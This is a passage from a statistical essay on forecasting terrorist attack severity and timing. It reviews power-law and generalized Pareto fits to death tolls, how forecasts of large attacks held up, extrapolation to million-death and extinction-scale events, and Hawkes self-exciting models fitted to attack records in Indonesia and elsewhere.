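Reich and Porter's near-zero figure is less damaging than it looks because, like Clauset and Woodard, they left September 11 out of the data. The largest of the 33 remaining attacks with more than 100 deaths killed about 500 people, so it isn't surprising that a flexible curve fitted to them has a light tail. Leaving September 11 out makes sense for judging whether it was an outlier, but a forecast of future attacks should include it. Reich and Porter also found that the power-law estimate was much less sensitive to the choice of threshold than their own.

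Mohler (2013) identified a weakness in using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to choose x_min. At very large sizes, the empirical and fitted cumulative curves are both close to 1, so the gap between them is small even if the model is badly wrong about the largest attacks. The distance therefore depends mostly on moderate attacks. Mohler looked at bombings, the type of attack that Clauset and Woodard thought most likely to reach the size of September 11 (a 37% chance over the period). The fitted power law visibly departed from the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings. When he fitted a separate power law to bombings with more than 80 deaths, the chance dropped to about 4%. However, he had picked 80 by eye, the evidence for the separate power law was modest (p = 0.07), and he acknowledged that the sample might be too small.

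A rough check on the whole dataset shows a milder version of the same pattern. With α = 2.4, the 994 attacks in the tail should include about 100 with more than 50 deaths, just under 40 with more than 100, and 4 with more than 500. Reich and Porter's counts, including September 11, are 103 attacks with more than 50 deaths and 34 with more than 100. Only September 11 clearly exceeded 500, and Sinjar was borderline. The power law therefore fits well up to about 100 deaths. It predicts more attacks above 500 than occurred, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

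Schoenberg (2013) proposed another distribution with a lighter tail, the tapered Pareto, which follows a power law at first and falls off exponentially at very large sizes. Seismologists have found that it fits some earthquake records slightly better than a pure power law, and Schoenberg thought September 11 might be an outlier under it. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman had already tested a very similar distribution on the terrorism data, including September 11, and found that the exponential cut-off did not significantly improve the fit (p = 0.70). This does not rule out a cut-off above 2,749 deaths, where there are no data.

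Schoenberg also warned against reading a good fit as evidence that attacks are independent, because death tolls can follow a power law whether or not one attack affects the next. Gill (2013) doubted that attacks over 40 years come from a single distribution, and suggested that the two groups of x_min estimates (around 10, and at 4 or 5) may reflect different eras of terrorism. Home-grown terrorism had declined in Western Europe, for example, while India had become a frequent target. A mixture of eras could still produce a smooth curve, but that curve would describe future attacks only if the mixture stayed the same.

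Even the 90% intervals may be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the bootstrap on simulated data for which they knew the true probability of a catastrophe. They used three distributions, each with x_min either fixed at 10 or estimated, and generated 1,000 datasets for each of the six combinations. In four combinations, the 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time, as they should. For data that combined real small attacks with a power law above ten deaths, they contained it only 64% of the time when x_min was fixed. For data from a generalized Pareto distribution with an estimated x_min, they contained it 71% of the time, because the procedure tended to choose too low an x_min and too heavy a tail. This second failure supports the critics, since terrorism data may well resemble a generalized Pareto distribution more than an exact power law.

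In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), Clauset and Woodard accept that choosing the threshold x_min is an unsolved problem, because raising it changes the sample size and the usual methods for comparing models then don't apply. They argue that flexible models are more likely to overfit when a high threshold leaves few attacks, and that a simple model offers some protection against this. Their argument is fair for an estimate based on 33 attacks, but a simple model can still be wrong.

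They also argue that the power law deserves some priority because it is the only tail with a published explanation of how terrorism might produce it. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch offered one such explanation in 2007. They assumed that an attack's potential death toll grows exponentially, at rate a, while a group plans it, and that the group faces a constant risk b of arrest or of giving up. Few plots then last long enough to become very deadly, and the death tolls of those that go ahead follow a power law with α = 1 + b/a. If governments keep b slightly above a, α is slightly above 2.

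Clauset, Young and Gleditsch call this a toy model and admit that its assumptions are unrealistic. According to the reply, researchers still debate which mechanism is right, if any, so the argument only slightly favors the power law. The model does suggest how AI could make the historical exponent outdated. If AI speeds up planning without making plots easier to detect, a rises, α falls, and very deadly attacks become a larger share of the total.

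### The forecasts for 2012–2021

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths between 2012 and 2021. They put September 11 back into the data and assumed that the severity distribution would not change. They gave results for three possible numbers of attacks per year rather than predicting one. With 400 deadly attacks a year, as in 1998–2002, the chance was 4–12%. With 2,000 a year, the level of 2007, it was 19–46%, and with 10,000 a year it was 64–94%. The lower figure in each range comes from the log-normal and the higher from the power law. Mohler pointed out that the number of attacks mattered more than the choice of tail.

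To forecast that number, Mohler fitted a shared-cause model to attacks with ten or more deaths in the Global Terrorism Database. In this model, the rate of attacks drifts at random but tends to return to its average. The model gave most of the probability to 1,000 to 3,000 attacks of that size in the decade. If about 8% of deadly attacks kill ten or more, as in RAND-MIPT, that means roughly 1,200 to 3,600 deadly attacks a year, so Mohler thought the middle scenario was the most likely.

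White (2013) was more sceptical about forecasting rare human acts from their history. Someone using the record of US presidents in 1864 would have predicted no assassinations over the next 40 years, but there were three. Using those 40 years to forecast the twentieth century, they would have predicted about five in 1902, but there was only one. White also noted that people misjudge such probabilities. An 11–35% chance over 40 years sounds ominous, while the equivalent daily chance, around 1 in 100,000, sounds negligible.

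No terrorist attack between 2012 and 2021 killed as many as 2,749 people. Judging the forecasts also requires the number of attacks, which we can't get from the original database because RAND's records end in 2009. The Global Terrorism Database lists roughly 8,500 to 17,000 attacks a year from 2012 to 2019, and about half of them killed someone. The true number of deadly attacks was therefore probably between the middle and high scenarios. The number of attacks with ten or more deaths was probably above Mohler's range, since 5,000 deadly attacks a year would mean about 4,000 of that size over the decade.

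At 5,000 deadly attacks a year, Clauset and Woodard's models would have given the chance of such an attack in a decade as about 41% with the log-normal tail and 77% with the power law. No such attack occurred. That outcome had a probability of 59% under the log-normal and 23% under the power law, so it favours the log-normal by a factor of about two and a half. This is weak evidence, and it is weaker still if the Global Terrorism Database includes many attacks that RAND would have left out, because fewer attacks would bring the two forecasts closer together.

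The size of the largest attack is a somewhat stronger test. In June 2014, Islamic State killed about 1,600 captured Iraqi military recruits near Tikrit, and the Global Terrorism Database counts the massacre as a terrorist attack. With α = 2.4 and 5,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance of a decade with no attack larger than this one is about 3%. The chance rises to 26% with 2,000 attacks a year, or to about 13% with 5,000 attacks a year and α = 2.5. The power law with α = 2.4 seems to have predicted too many very large attacks for this decade, as its critics would have expected, but a power law with a slightly lighter tail would be consistent with what happened.

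This test depends on disputed death tolls. After Boko Haram attacked the Nigerian town of Baga in January 2015, Amnesty International reported that as many as 2,000 people might have died, while the Nigerian military said 150. If the higher figure is right, the 3% becomes about 8%. A stricter definition of terrorism might exclude the killing of captured soldiers, which would lower the largest death toll, but it would also reduce the number of attacks. To score such a prediction fairly, a forecaster has to choose the database and the rules for counting deaths before the forecast period begins.

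## Extending the fit to disasters larger than any on record

The deadliest attack in the RAND-MIPT data killed 2,749 people, but forecasts of AI misuse often concern events that kill a million or more. A forecaster who extends the fitted curve to a million deaths assumes that the tail keeps the same exponent and never reaches a limit, and that whatever leads to attacks with tens or hundreds of deaths can also lead to one with a million. The record offers little support for either assumption. Clauset and Woodard's estimate for September 11 already extrapolated to 5.5 times the largest attack in their fit, and a million deaths is 364 times the September 11 toll.

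### From 2,749 deaths to a million

Under a power law, attacks that kill at least a million people are 364^(α−1) times rarer than attacks that kill at least 2,749. With α = 2.4, they are about 3,800 times rarer. Clauset and Woodard estimated a 30% chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths in 40 years, or a rate of 0.0089 a year. The rate of attacks that kill at least a million people is then about 2 in a million a year.

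For international attacks alone, they estimated α at 1.93 and the 40-year chance at 47.5%, which is a rate of 0.016 a year. These values give a multiplier of 0.0042 and a rate of million-death attacks of about 7 in 100,000 a year, nearly 30 times the previous estimate.

These two results contradict each other, because international attacks are a subset of all attacks and cannot be more frequent. In a mixture of power laws, the component with the heaviest tail dominates at very large sizes, even if it contributes few of the events. International attacks made up only 12% of the database, so they had little influence on the overall fit, and α = 2.4 may be too high for extrapolation. But 1.93 may be too low, since it comes from a fit to every attack with at least one death, and most of those were small. Clauset and Woodard trust the full dataset more and advise caution with subsets.

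An error in α also has a larger effect the further the fit is extended. If α is off by 0.1, which is Clauset and Woodard's standard error, the estimated chance that an attack in the tail kills at least 2,749 people changes by a factor of 1.8, and the chance that it kills at least a million changes by a factor of 3.2.

The generalized Pareto distribution, which Reich and Porter fitted to the same attacks, lets the data decide whether the tail has a limit. The chance that an event above the threshold u exceeds x is

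(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with α = 1 + 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential. If ξ is negative, no event can be larger than u − σ/ξ. The ordinary power law is the special case in which σ = ξu.

Extreme value theory supports using this distribution because, for a wide range of distributions, the part above a high enough threshold is approximately generalized Pareto. A forecaster therefore need not know the true distribution, but the theory does not specify how high the threshold must be. Reich and Porter's estimate of ξ fell from 0.56 with a threshold of 10 deaths to 0.34 with a threshold of 50 and −0.03 with a threshold of 100. The table shows their fits extended to a million deaths, alongside the two power laws.

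| Model | Chance of an attack with 2,749 or more deaths in 40 years | Yearly rate of attacks with a million or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, international attacks | 48% | 7 in 100,000 |
| Power law, all attacks | 30% | 2 in a million |
| Generalized Pareto, threshold 10 | 9% | 6 in 100 million |
| Generalized Pareto, threshold 50 | 1% | less than 1 in 100 billion |
| Generalized Pareto, threshold 100 | almost 0 | 0 |

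The zero in the last row is not reassuring because it depends on the estimate ξ = −0.03. At that value, the largest possible attack kills about 3,300 people, barely more than died on September 11, and there is no physical reason for such a limit. The estimate comes from 33 attacks, and the 90% interval for ξ runs from −0.45 to 0.25, so the data cannot show whether a limit exists. Reich and Porter quote a paper on extreme weather that says extrapolating beyond the data "requires an act of faith" in the model.

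### Caps and tapers

No event can kill more than the world's population of about 8 billion. The effect of this cap on expected deaths depends on α. The next table gives the expected deaths per event for power laws that start at ten deaths, counting any event above the cap as 8 billion deaths.

| Cap on deaths | α = 2.4 | α = 1.93 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33 | 99 | 620 |
| 1 million | 35 | 190 | 6,300 |
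| 8 billion | 35 | 470 | 570,000 |

When α is above 2, the largest events are so rare that they add little to the average. When α is 2 or below, the average keeps growing as the cap rises. With α = 1.5, for example, a cap a hundred times higher means about ten times as many expected deaths. For α in this range, a forecast of expected deaths depends mainly on the cap the forecaster chose. The chance of exceeding a million deaths is the same under any cap above a million, so it is safer to report.

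The tapered Pareto distribution, which Schoenberg suggested for terrorism, limits event sizes gradually. It multiplies the power law's chance of exceeding x by exp(−(x − x_min)/θ), where θ is roughly the size at which the taper becomes strong. Schoenberg notes some evidence that it also fits wildfires better than a pure power law. If θ is 10,000 deaths, the taper lowers the chance of an attack with at least 2,749 deaths by only about a quarter, which nobody could detect in the terrorism record. But it multiplies the chance of at least a million deaths by about exp(−100), which makes such an attack practically impossible.

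Since the data can't reveal a taper of this kind, a forecaster has to judge it from the type of weapon. A bomb can kill only the people near it, so conventional explosives almost certainly have a limit far below a million deaths. A contagious pathogen might have no limit short of the world's population.

### An extrapolation to human extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated the risk that biological weapons cause human extinction by extending power laws to 5 billion deaths. This method, which they call "Naive Power Law Extrapolation", is one of three they tried. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, they took the chance of exceeding x deaths to be x^(−0.5), which means α = 1.5. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then 0.000014. They assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that so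 many deaths would lead to extinction, which gives a yearly extinction risk of 1.4 in a million.

For war, they used α = 1.41, based on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997. About one war in 10,000 would then kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons would cause such a death toll, and a 10% chance that extinction would follow. This gives a 5 in 10 million chance of extinction from biological warfare each year.

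Millett and Snyder-Beattie admit that their figures could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, but they give two reasons for using them. They consider the historical record a conservative basis because it leaves out future technology that could make biological weapons much easier to build. They also argue, correctly, that uncertainty about a very small risk usually raises its expected value. If the two power-law rates for a million deaths, 2 in a million and 7 in 100,000, are equally plausible, their average is 3.6 in 100,000, which is about half the higher rate but 18 times the lower one.

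Large errors are also acceptable for their purpose, which was to compare spending on extinction risks with spending on ordinary biosecurity. When they counted future generations, spending on extinction risks was at least 100 times more cost-effective, even with their lowest estimate of the risk.

However, the terrorism figure is poorly supported as a forecast of attacks. An exponent of 1.5 matches the one that Clauset, Young and Gleditsch estimated from 19 chemical and biological attacks, with a standard error of 0.2. At 5 billion deaths, changing the exponent by 0.2 changes the figure by a factor of almost 90. The exponent also describes deaths and injuries combined, so it is a poor guide to deaths alone.

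The assumed rate of one attack a year is too high for this calculation. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, including hoaxes and threats. Only one, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed anyone. Their formula covers attacks that kill at least one person, so using the rate of deadly attacks would cut the estimate about fortyfold. Other counts are no more helpful for fitting a tail. *From pandemics to preparedness*, a review of biosecurity threats, cites 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019.

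The estimate for war may instead be too low, because its formula starts the power law at one death. If the 97 wars each killed at least 1,000 people, as the wars in Clauset's study did, the curve should start at 1,000 deaths, which would make the estimate about 17 times higher.

### Different weapons have different tails

The overall fit mostly describes bombings and shootings, because these make up most attacks. When Clauset and Woodard fit weapon types separately, they estimated the 40-year chance of an attack with at least 2,749 deaths at 37% for explosives and 2.3% for chemical and biological weapons.

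Clauset, Young and Gleditsch estimated α at 2.52 for explosives and 1.5 for chemical and biological weapons. If these exponents applied to deaths, chemical and biological attacks would be more common than bombings above roughly 50,000 deaths, and about 20 times as common at a million. The exact figures can't be trusted, because one of the exponents was estimated from only 19 attacks. But they show why thousands of records of bombings add little to an estimate for a million deaths, which depends on a few chemical and biological attacks.

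Very large disasters have happened, but terrorism caused none of them. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a blog post, counts 11 wars, famines and epidemics since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, or about two a century. Events that kill at least 10% are about a tenth as frequent, which corresponds to α = 2. The post suggests that a disaster becomes global only if it starts at that scale, as a change in climate does, or has a way of growing, such as self-replication or the coordination of many people. The release of a contagious pathogen has such a way of growing, unlike a conventional bombing.

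This is a reason to reject the extrapolation from bombings, but not to treat million-death attacks as impossible. *Overstatements and Understatements in the Debate on Synthetic Biology, Bioterrorism and Ethics* points out that past bioterrorists' failure to use advanced technology does not show that future ones will also fail to use it. If AI makes such technology easier to use, the curve fitted to past attacks could be far too low.

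### If harm no longer depends on the size of the group

A forecaster could have more confidence in an extrapolation if the power law came from a known mechanism that would still operate at much larger sizes. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) describes one candidate, extending earlier work by the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues. In this model, a large, fixed pool of radicalized people form groups. Any two groups can merge, and any group can break up into individuals. Every group, including a lone individual, is equally likely to attack at any moment, and the death toll is proportional to the number of members.

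Let n_k be the number of groups with k members. In the main version of the model, groups of sizes i and j merge at a rate proportional to i × j, the number of possible contacts between their members. If the pool is large, merging is much more frequent than breaking up, so n_k is stable when mergers create groups of size k as fast as they absorb them:

½ Σ (i n_i)(j n_j) = k n_k Σ j n_j.

The sum on the left covers all pairs with i + j = k, and the sum on the right covers groups of every size. In the solution, k n_k falls as k^(−3/2) for large k, so n_k falls as k^(−5/2). Because deaths are proportional to group size, death tolls follow a power law with α = 5/2. The reason groups break up, whether police action or internal quarrels, does not affect the exponent.

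The prediction is close to the measured 2.4, but this is weak evidence for the model because the planning-time model in the previous section can produce the same exponent. Clauset and Wiegel have only anecdotal evidence that groups merge in this way, and they say a direct test of the link between group size and deaths seems impossible without data from inside terrorist organizations.

Taken literally, the model also gives a reason not to extrapolate to a million deaths. Ten hijackers carried out the attack on New York. If deaths are proportional to the number of attackers, killing a million people would take about 3,600 attackers, and a secret group of that size is hard to imagine. An attack on this scale would probably need a weapon that makes deaths no longer proportional to the number of attackers.

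AI could change this link between group size k and deaths in several ways. If deaths are proportional to k^c instead of k, the tail exponent α becomes 1 + 1.5/c. If AI makes every group ten times as deadly, c stays at 1 and α at 2.5, but attacks above any given large death toll become about 32 times as frequent (10^1.5). If AI helps large groups most, c rises, and at c = 1.5, α falls to 2 and the mean becomes infinite.

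If AI mainly helps small groups catch up, c falls and the tail gets lighter, but the danger may still increase a great deal, and a forecaster watching only α would miss the increase. In the model, about four-fifths of all groups are lone individuals, and only about one group in 3,000 has 100 members or more. If every group could do as much harm as a group of 100 does now, attacks of at least that severity would become about 3,000 times as frequent.

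It is unclear which of these is happening. The interviews with former Boko Haram members described earlier suggest that ordinary fighters depended on specialists to use AI, so in that case AI helped a large organization rather than individuals acting alone.

### The dispute over epidemic deaths

Past epidemics are a closer comparison than past bombings for a weapon that spreads by itself. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) analyzed 72 epidemics between 429 BC and 2020 that each killed at least 1,000 people. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the one-third that killed more than about 200,000 and estimated ξ at 1.62 (standard error 0.52), which corresponds to α ≈ 0.62 and an infinite mean.

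The mean death toll can't be infinite when the number of people is finite, so Cirillo and Taleb capped death tolls at the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion. They applied a logarithmic formula that hardly changes ordinary death tolls but stretches values near the cap towards infinity. They then fitted the tail to the stretched values and converted the result back. The estimated mean for epidemics above the threshold was 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the data. The mean in the data is lower because a sample this small probably leaves out the worst events that could occur.

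*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalyzed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution fits all of them well. A power law was adequate for the 21 largest, those with more than about 360,000 deaths. But when Corral simulated data from the log-normal, the largest simulated epidemics also appeared to follow a power law, and the simulations reproduced the other patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of one. Corral's estimate of α also kept rising with the threshold, from 1.34 at 33,000 deaths to above 2 at the highest thresholds, which is expected from a log-normal but not from a true power law.

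Both analyses depend on a poor record. It contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, and Corral easily found ten missing Spanish epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths. Cirillo and Taleb changed each death toll at random by up to 20% and still found an infinite mean, but changing the tolls does not correct for unrecorded epidemics.

Corral is right that the data do not establish a power law, but the disagreement with Cirillo and Taleb has only a modest effect on a forecast. Cirillo and Taleb's fit implies that about 0.4% of epidemics that kill 1,000 people go on to kill a billion, and Corral's log-normal implies about 0.25%. Corral's power-law fit, which starts at 33,000 deaths, implies 1.7%, so the choice of threshold matters more than the choice between a power law and a log-normal.

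The expected number of deaths is far more sensitive to the choice of model. For an epidemic that has already killed a million people, Corral calculated an expected final toll of 21 million from the historical average and 109 million from the log-normal. The expected toll is infinite under the fitted power law if deaths are not capped.

Corral also gives a theoretical reason to expect a power law. In a simple model of contagion, epidemics die out quickly if each case infects fewer than one other person on average, and can grow without limit if each infects more than one. If the average is exactly one, epidemic sizes follow a power law with α = 1.5. A large epidemic provokes countermeasures that push the average down towards one, so many large epidemics may end up with an average close to one. The argument might not apply to a deliberate attack, because an attacker could release a pathogen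 in many places at once or design it to defeat countermeasures.

### Dragon kings

Power laws and log-normals both assume that the largest events come from the same distribution as the small ones. The physicist Didier Sornette argues that some extreme events, which he calls "dragon kings", come from a separate mechanism that amplifies them beyond what the rest of the distribution would predict. One example in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) is a material under stress. Small cracks release energy in amounts that follow a power law, but the final break releases many times more than the largest crack before it. Another example is Paris, which is several times larger than the sizes of other French cities would predict. Sornette attributes this to centuries of centralized government.

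His example from finance shows how dependence between events can produce an outlier. A one-day fall of 10% in the Nasdaq index happens about once in four years, or one trading day in a thousand. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 4 million years. Yet crashes of this size have happened several times in recent decades, because one large fall makes another more likely. An analyst who counts each day separately will record three ordinary bad days and miss the crash.

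Dragon kings are hard to tell from ordinary large draws. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, devised a test for departures from a power-law tail because extreme values can look like outliers by chance. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, see clear evidence of dragon kings in many systems but call the field "very delicate and difficult", partly because data are scarce. The review *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) describes the evidence as inconclusive in several cases.

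September 11 is the obvious candidate for a terrorist attack produced by a separate mechanism, since it killed 5.5 times as many people as the next largest attack in Clauset and Woodard's data. Under a power law, the chance that the largest event is at least r times the second largest is r^(−(α−1)). With α = 2.4 and r = 5.5, this is about 9%, so the gap is unusual but does not require a separate mechanism.

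An engineered pandemic could be a dragon king even if September 11 was not, because contagion would multiply the harm as no bombing can. The frequency of smaller attacks would then be almost useless for estimating how often such a pandemic occurs, so a forecaster would have to estimate the chance of each step needed to cause one.

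## Fitting models in which one attack raises the chance of the next

A severity distribution does not include the dates of attacks, so it cannot show whether they come in bursts. A forecaster can first test the dates for clustering, and use a more complicated model only if a Poisson process does not fit them.

### Checking for clustering

Porter and White (2012), in *Self-Exciting Hurdle Models for Terrorist Activity*, studied attacks in Indonesia and Timor-Leste, using daily counts from the Global Terrorism Database. From 1994 to 2000 there were 250 attacks, spread over 158 of the 2,557 days.

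These counts have a dispersion index of about 7, far above the Poisson value of 1. But leaving out a single day with 36 attacks lowers the index to 2.4, and leaving out the four busiest days lowers it to 1.4. Attackers probably coordinated many of the attacks on those days.

A forecaster can count coordinated attacks as one event by recording only whether each day had an attack. The index can't exceed 1 when calculated from these daily records, so the forecaster has to count attack days over longer periods, such as months. The periods should be longer than the bursts, but longer periods leave fewer counts to compare. With 84 monthly counts, a Poisson process would usually give an index between about 0.7 and 1.3.

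Another check compares the standard deviation of the gaps between events with their mean. The two are equal in a constant-rate Poisson process. Bursts produce many short gaps and a few very long ones, so the standard deviation exceeds the mean. This check doesn't require choosing a counting period, but it ignores the order of the gaps, and a rate that slowly rises or falls can also produce a mixture of short and long gaps.

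Ripley's K-function shows whether events cluster over days, weeks or months. For each event, the forecaster counts the events in the following t days, then averages these counts and compares the average with what a Poisson process would give. The forecaster repeats this for many values of t. The events can also be weighted to allow for a rate that is known to change.

Porter and White did this for the Indonesian attack days, allowing for a trend and a seasonal pattern. They then simulated 1,000 datasets with the same trend and seasonal pattern but no other clustering. The K-function for the real data was well above the range containing 95% of the simulated ones, so the attack days clustered more than this trend and seasonal pattern could explain.

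### The Hawkes process

In the self-exciting, or Hawkes, process introduced earlier, the rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + n Σ g(t − t_i).

Here μ is the background rate, n is the branching ratio (the average number of events each event directly triggers), and the sum covers the times t_i of all earlier events. The function g is the probability density of the delay between an event and one it directly triggers.

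Suppose μ is 0.01 a day, n is 0.5, and the delays are exponentially distributed with an average of 10 days. Each event then adds 0.5/10, or 0.05, to the daily rate, so an isolated event raises the rate from 0.01 to 0.06. The extra 0.05 halves about every seven days. Another event during that time adds 0.05 to whatever remains.

The long-run rate follows from a short calculation. If events occur at an average rate of Λ, they trigger others at a rate of nΛ, so Λ = μ + nΛ, and therefore

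Λ = μ/(1 − n).

In the example, this is 0.02 a day. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) points out that n is therefore also the share of events that earlier events triggered, if the background rate is constant and n is below 1.

A background event and all the events it triggers, directly or indirectly, form a cluster. The background event triggers n others on average, these trigger n² more, and so on. The mean cluster size is therefore 1 + n + n² + …, which equals 1/(1 − n) when n < 1.

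The dispersion index depends on how much the cluster sizes vary. Call the mean size m and its variance V. A cluster consists of one event plus a Poisson number of smaller clusters, each with the same size distribution as the whole, so V = n(V + m²). Solving this gives a mean *squared* size of 1/(1 − n)³. Clusters begin as a Poisson process, so the formula used earlier for coordinated attacks applies. Dividing the mean squared size by the mean size gives the index stated earlier:

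1/(1 − n)².

The formula holds for counting periods much longer than the clusters. Shorter periods split clusters and give a lower index.

| Branching ratio n | Mean cluster size | Long-run dispersion index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 |

A small error in n matters much more when n is close to 1 than when it is low. When n is above 1, unlimited growth is possible but not certain, as *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process* (2020) notes, because a cluster can still die out early by chance.

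### Estimating the parameters

Forecasters usually fit a Hawkes process by maximum likelihood, as they do a power law. The logarithm of the likelihood is

Σ ln λ(t_i) − ∫ λ(t) dt.

The sum is larger if the model gives a high rate at the times when events happened. The integral covers the whole record and equals the number of events the model predicts, so subtracting it penalizes a rate that is too high overall.

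No simple formula gives the best parameters, so a computer has to search for them. Reinhart warns that the log-likelihood can be nearly flat over large ranges of the parameters. Very different values of μ and n may then fit almost equally well, and the search may never converge.

A more stable method treats the cause of each event as missing information. Given provisional parameters, the probability that event i came from the background is μ/λ(t_i), and the probability that an earlier event j triggered it is n g(t_i − t_j)/λ(t_i). In the example above, an event five days after an isolated one has a 25% chance of being a background event. The computer adds up these probabilities to get the expected numbers of background and triggered events, uses them to calculate new values of μ and n, and repeats the process until the values stop changing. The 25% figure depends on the model being correct,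 so it is not independent evidence that one attack caused another.

Missing attacks from before and after the period the record covers can bias the result. If an attack shortly before the record starts triggered a later one, the model will tend to attribute the later one to the background. Attacks near the end of the record may trigger others after it closes. Both effects make n look too small. Reinhart cites simulations in which the usual standard errors were badly wrong for short and medium-length records. One can instead simulate many datasets from the fitted model, refit the model to each, and see how much the estimates vary, though this can also mislead when events are few.

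A residual check tests whether the fitted model explains the clustering. The forecaster replaces the date of each event with the model's expected number of events up to that date. If the model is right, the events on this new scale form a Poisson process with a rate of 1, so the dispersion index, the gaps and the K-function should show no clustering. Remaining bursts suggest that the model has too little triggering, the wrong delays or the wrong background rate.

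### Attacks in Indonesia, 1994–2007

Porter and White first modeled the number of attacks per day, ignoring the order of the days. A Poisson distribution predicted 227 days with one attack and practically none with three or more, but there were actually 130 days with one attack and 12 with three or more. They compared models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood. A lower AIC is better, and statisticians usually regard a difference of ten as strong evidence for the model with the lower AIC.

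The negative binomial distribution, which describes a Poisson count whose rate varies at random, fit better than the Poisson distribution (AIC 1,481.8 versus 1,988.0). But a goodness-of-fit test still rejected the negative binomial (p = 0.00016), because it predicted too few days with one attack and too many with two or three.

They therefore built a hurdle model, which treats whether a day has any attacks separately from how many it has. The probability of at least one attack on day t is

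p_t = 1 − exp(−X_t), where X_t = B_t + n Σ g(t − t_i).

B_t is the background, and the sum covers earlier attack days. This part is essentially a Hawkes process in daily steps, and the exponential keeps the probability below 1. Each attack day counts once, so a day with 36 coordinated attacks adds no more excitation than a day with one.

Porter and White tried twelve versions of this part, six with triggering and six without. The best version had triggering and a constant background, with an AIC of 1,075.2. The best version without triggering, which had a rising trend and a seasonal pattern, had a worse AIC of 1,136.8. Once the model included triggering, adding a trend or seasonal pattern to the background did not improve the AIC.

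In the best version, the background chance of an attack is 1.2% a day, and each attack day directly triggers about 0.89 more on average. The average delay is 37.5 days, but half of the triggered attack days come within 16 days. After an isolated attack day, the estimated chance of an attack is about 13% the next day, falling to about 1.9% after a month if no further attacks occur. The chance of at least one attack within 16 days of an isolated attack day is about 47%, compared with 18% from the background alone.

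The estimate of n is far from accurate to two decimal places. It ranges from 0.80 to 0.89 across the six versions with triggering, whose AICs differ by less than five. If the model is treated as a Hawkes process, that range implies a mean cluster size between 5 and 9 attack days and a dispersion index between 25 and about 80. The best version also implies a long-run average of about 40 attack days a year, while the record averages 23. That gap isn't enough to reject the model, because with so much clustering a seven-year total could easily be half or one and a half times its expected value. For the same reason, seven years of data provide little information about the long-run rate.

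Porter and White modelled the number of attacks on an attack day as a power law over whole numbers with an exponent of 2.86, which fitted well (p = 0.69). Allowing a heavier tail just after other attacks barely changed the AIC, from 241.0 to 240.5, and the effect lasted only a few days. They also tried a model in which a large set of attacks makes another less likely because it uses up resources or provokes a security response. This model did worse, with an AIC of 244.7.

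Porter and White then tested the models on 2001–2007. Each day they forecast the next day with each model, then updated its parameters once they knew the outcome. They scored each model by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes and subtracting the same total for a constant-rate model. The best model from the earlier period scored 27.0, and all six versions with triggering scored higher than any of the six without it.

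However, a curved trend with a seasonal pattern scored 21.6 without any triggering. A model in which attacks became more common and then less common over several years can therefore achieve most of the improvement over a constant rate. The remaining difference still matters, because the triggering model assigned the actual sequence of attack days about 200 times as much probability as the curved trend did.

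The triggering model also adapted to changes in the attack rate without anyone having to guess the shape of the trend. In 2000, a forecaster choosing a trend by AIC would have picked a straight line, which scored −18.2 because it kept rising after attacks had peaked. The triggering model is therefore useful for short-term forecasts even if attacks do not cause one another. Porter and White took its success as support for contagion between attacks, but accepted that changing political conditions might explain part of the clustering.

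### Differences between places and groups

Chuang and D'Orsogna (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism*, review similar fits for other countries. One study compared Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand and found large differences in the background rate, the strength of triggering and the time it took to fade. Another compared four districts of Iraq and found that triggering was weakest and faded fastest in Najaf, the quietest district. The Iraqi data were daily deaths, so a single attack that killed many people could look like a burst of events.

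The parameters also change over time within a single place. Researchers divided the Provisional Irish Republican Army's bombing campaign in Northern Ireland into five phases and fitted the model to each separately. When the group split into smaller cells, the background rate rose, while triggering became weaker and faded faster. Bombings in one county had little effect on bombings in another. Killings by British forces had a larger effect, and bombings increased much more after the deaths of Catholic civilians than after the deaths of the group's own members.

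Violence in Fallujah, Iraq, peaked three times between 2003 and 2007. A model with a changing background rate attributed the first peak mostly to triggering and the other two mostly to a rising background rate. According to Chuang and D'Orsogna, several studies with enough data differed from Porter and White in finding a constant background rate inadequate or consistently worse than a changing one.

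Jun and Cook (2022), in *Flexible Multivariate Spatio-Temporal Hawkes Process Models of Terrorism*, added location, so that an attack raises the rate most in particular places. They fitted their models to 3,170 Taliban attacks in Afghanistan between 2002 and 2013. In their best model, n was 1.00 (standard error 0.04), the highest value they allowed, and the average delay was 117 days. A version with a different delay curve and a fixed spatial range fitted less well. In that version, n was 0.85 and triggering faded over about two weeks.

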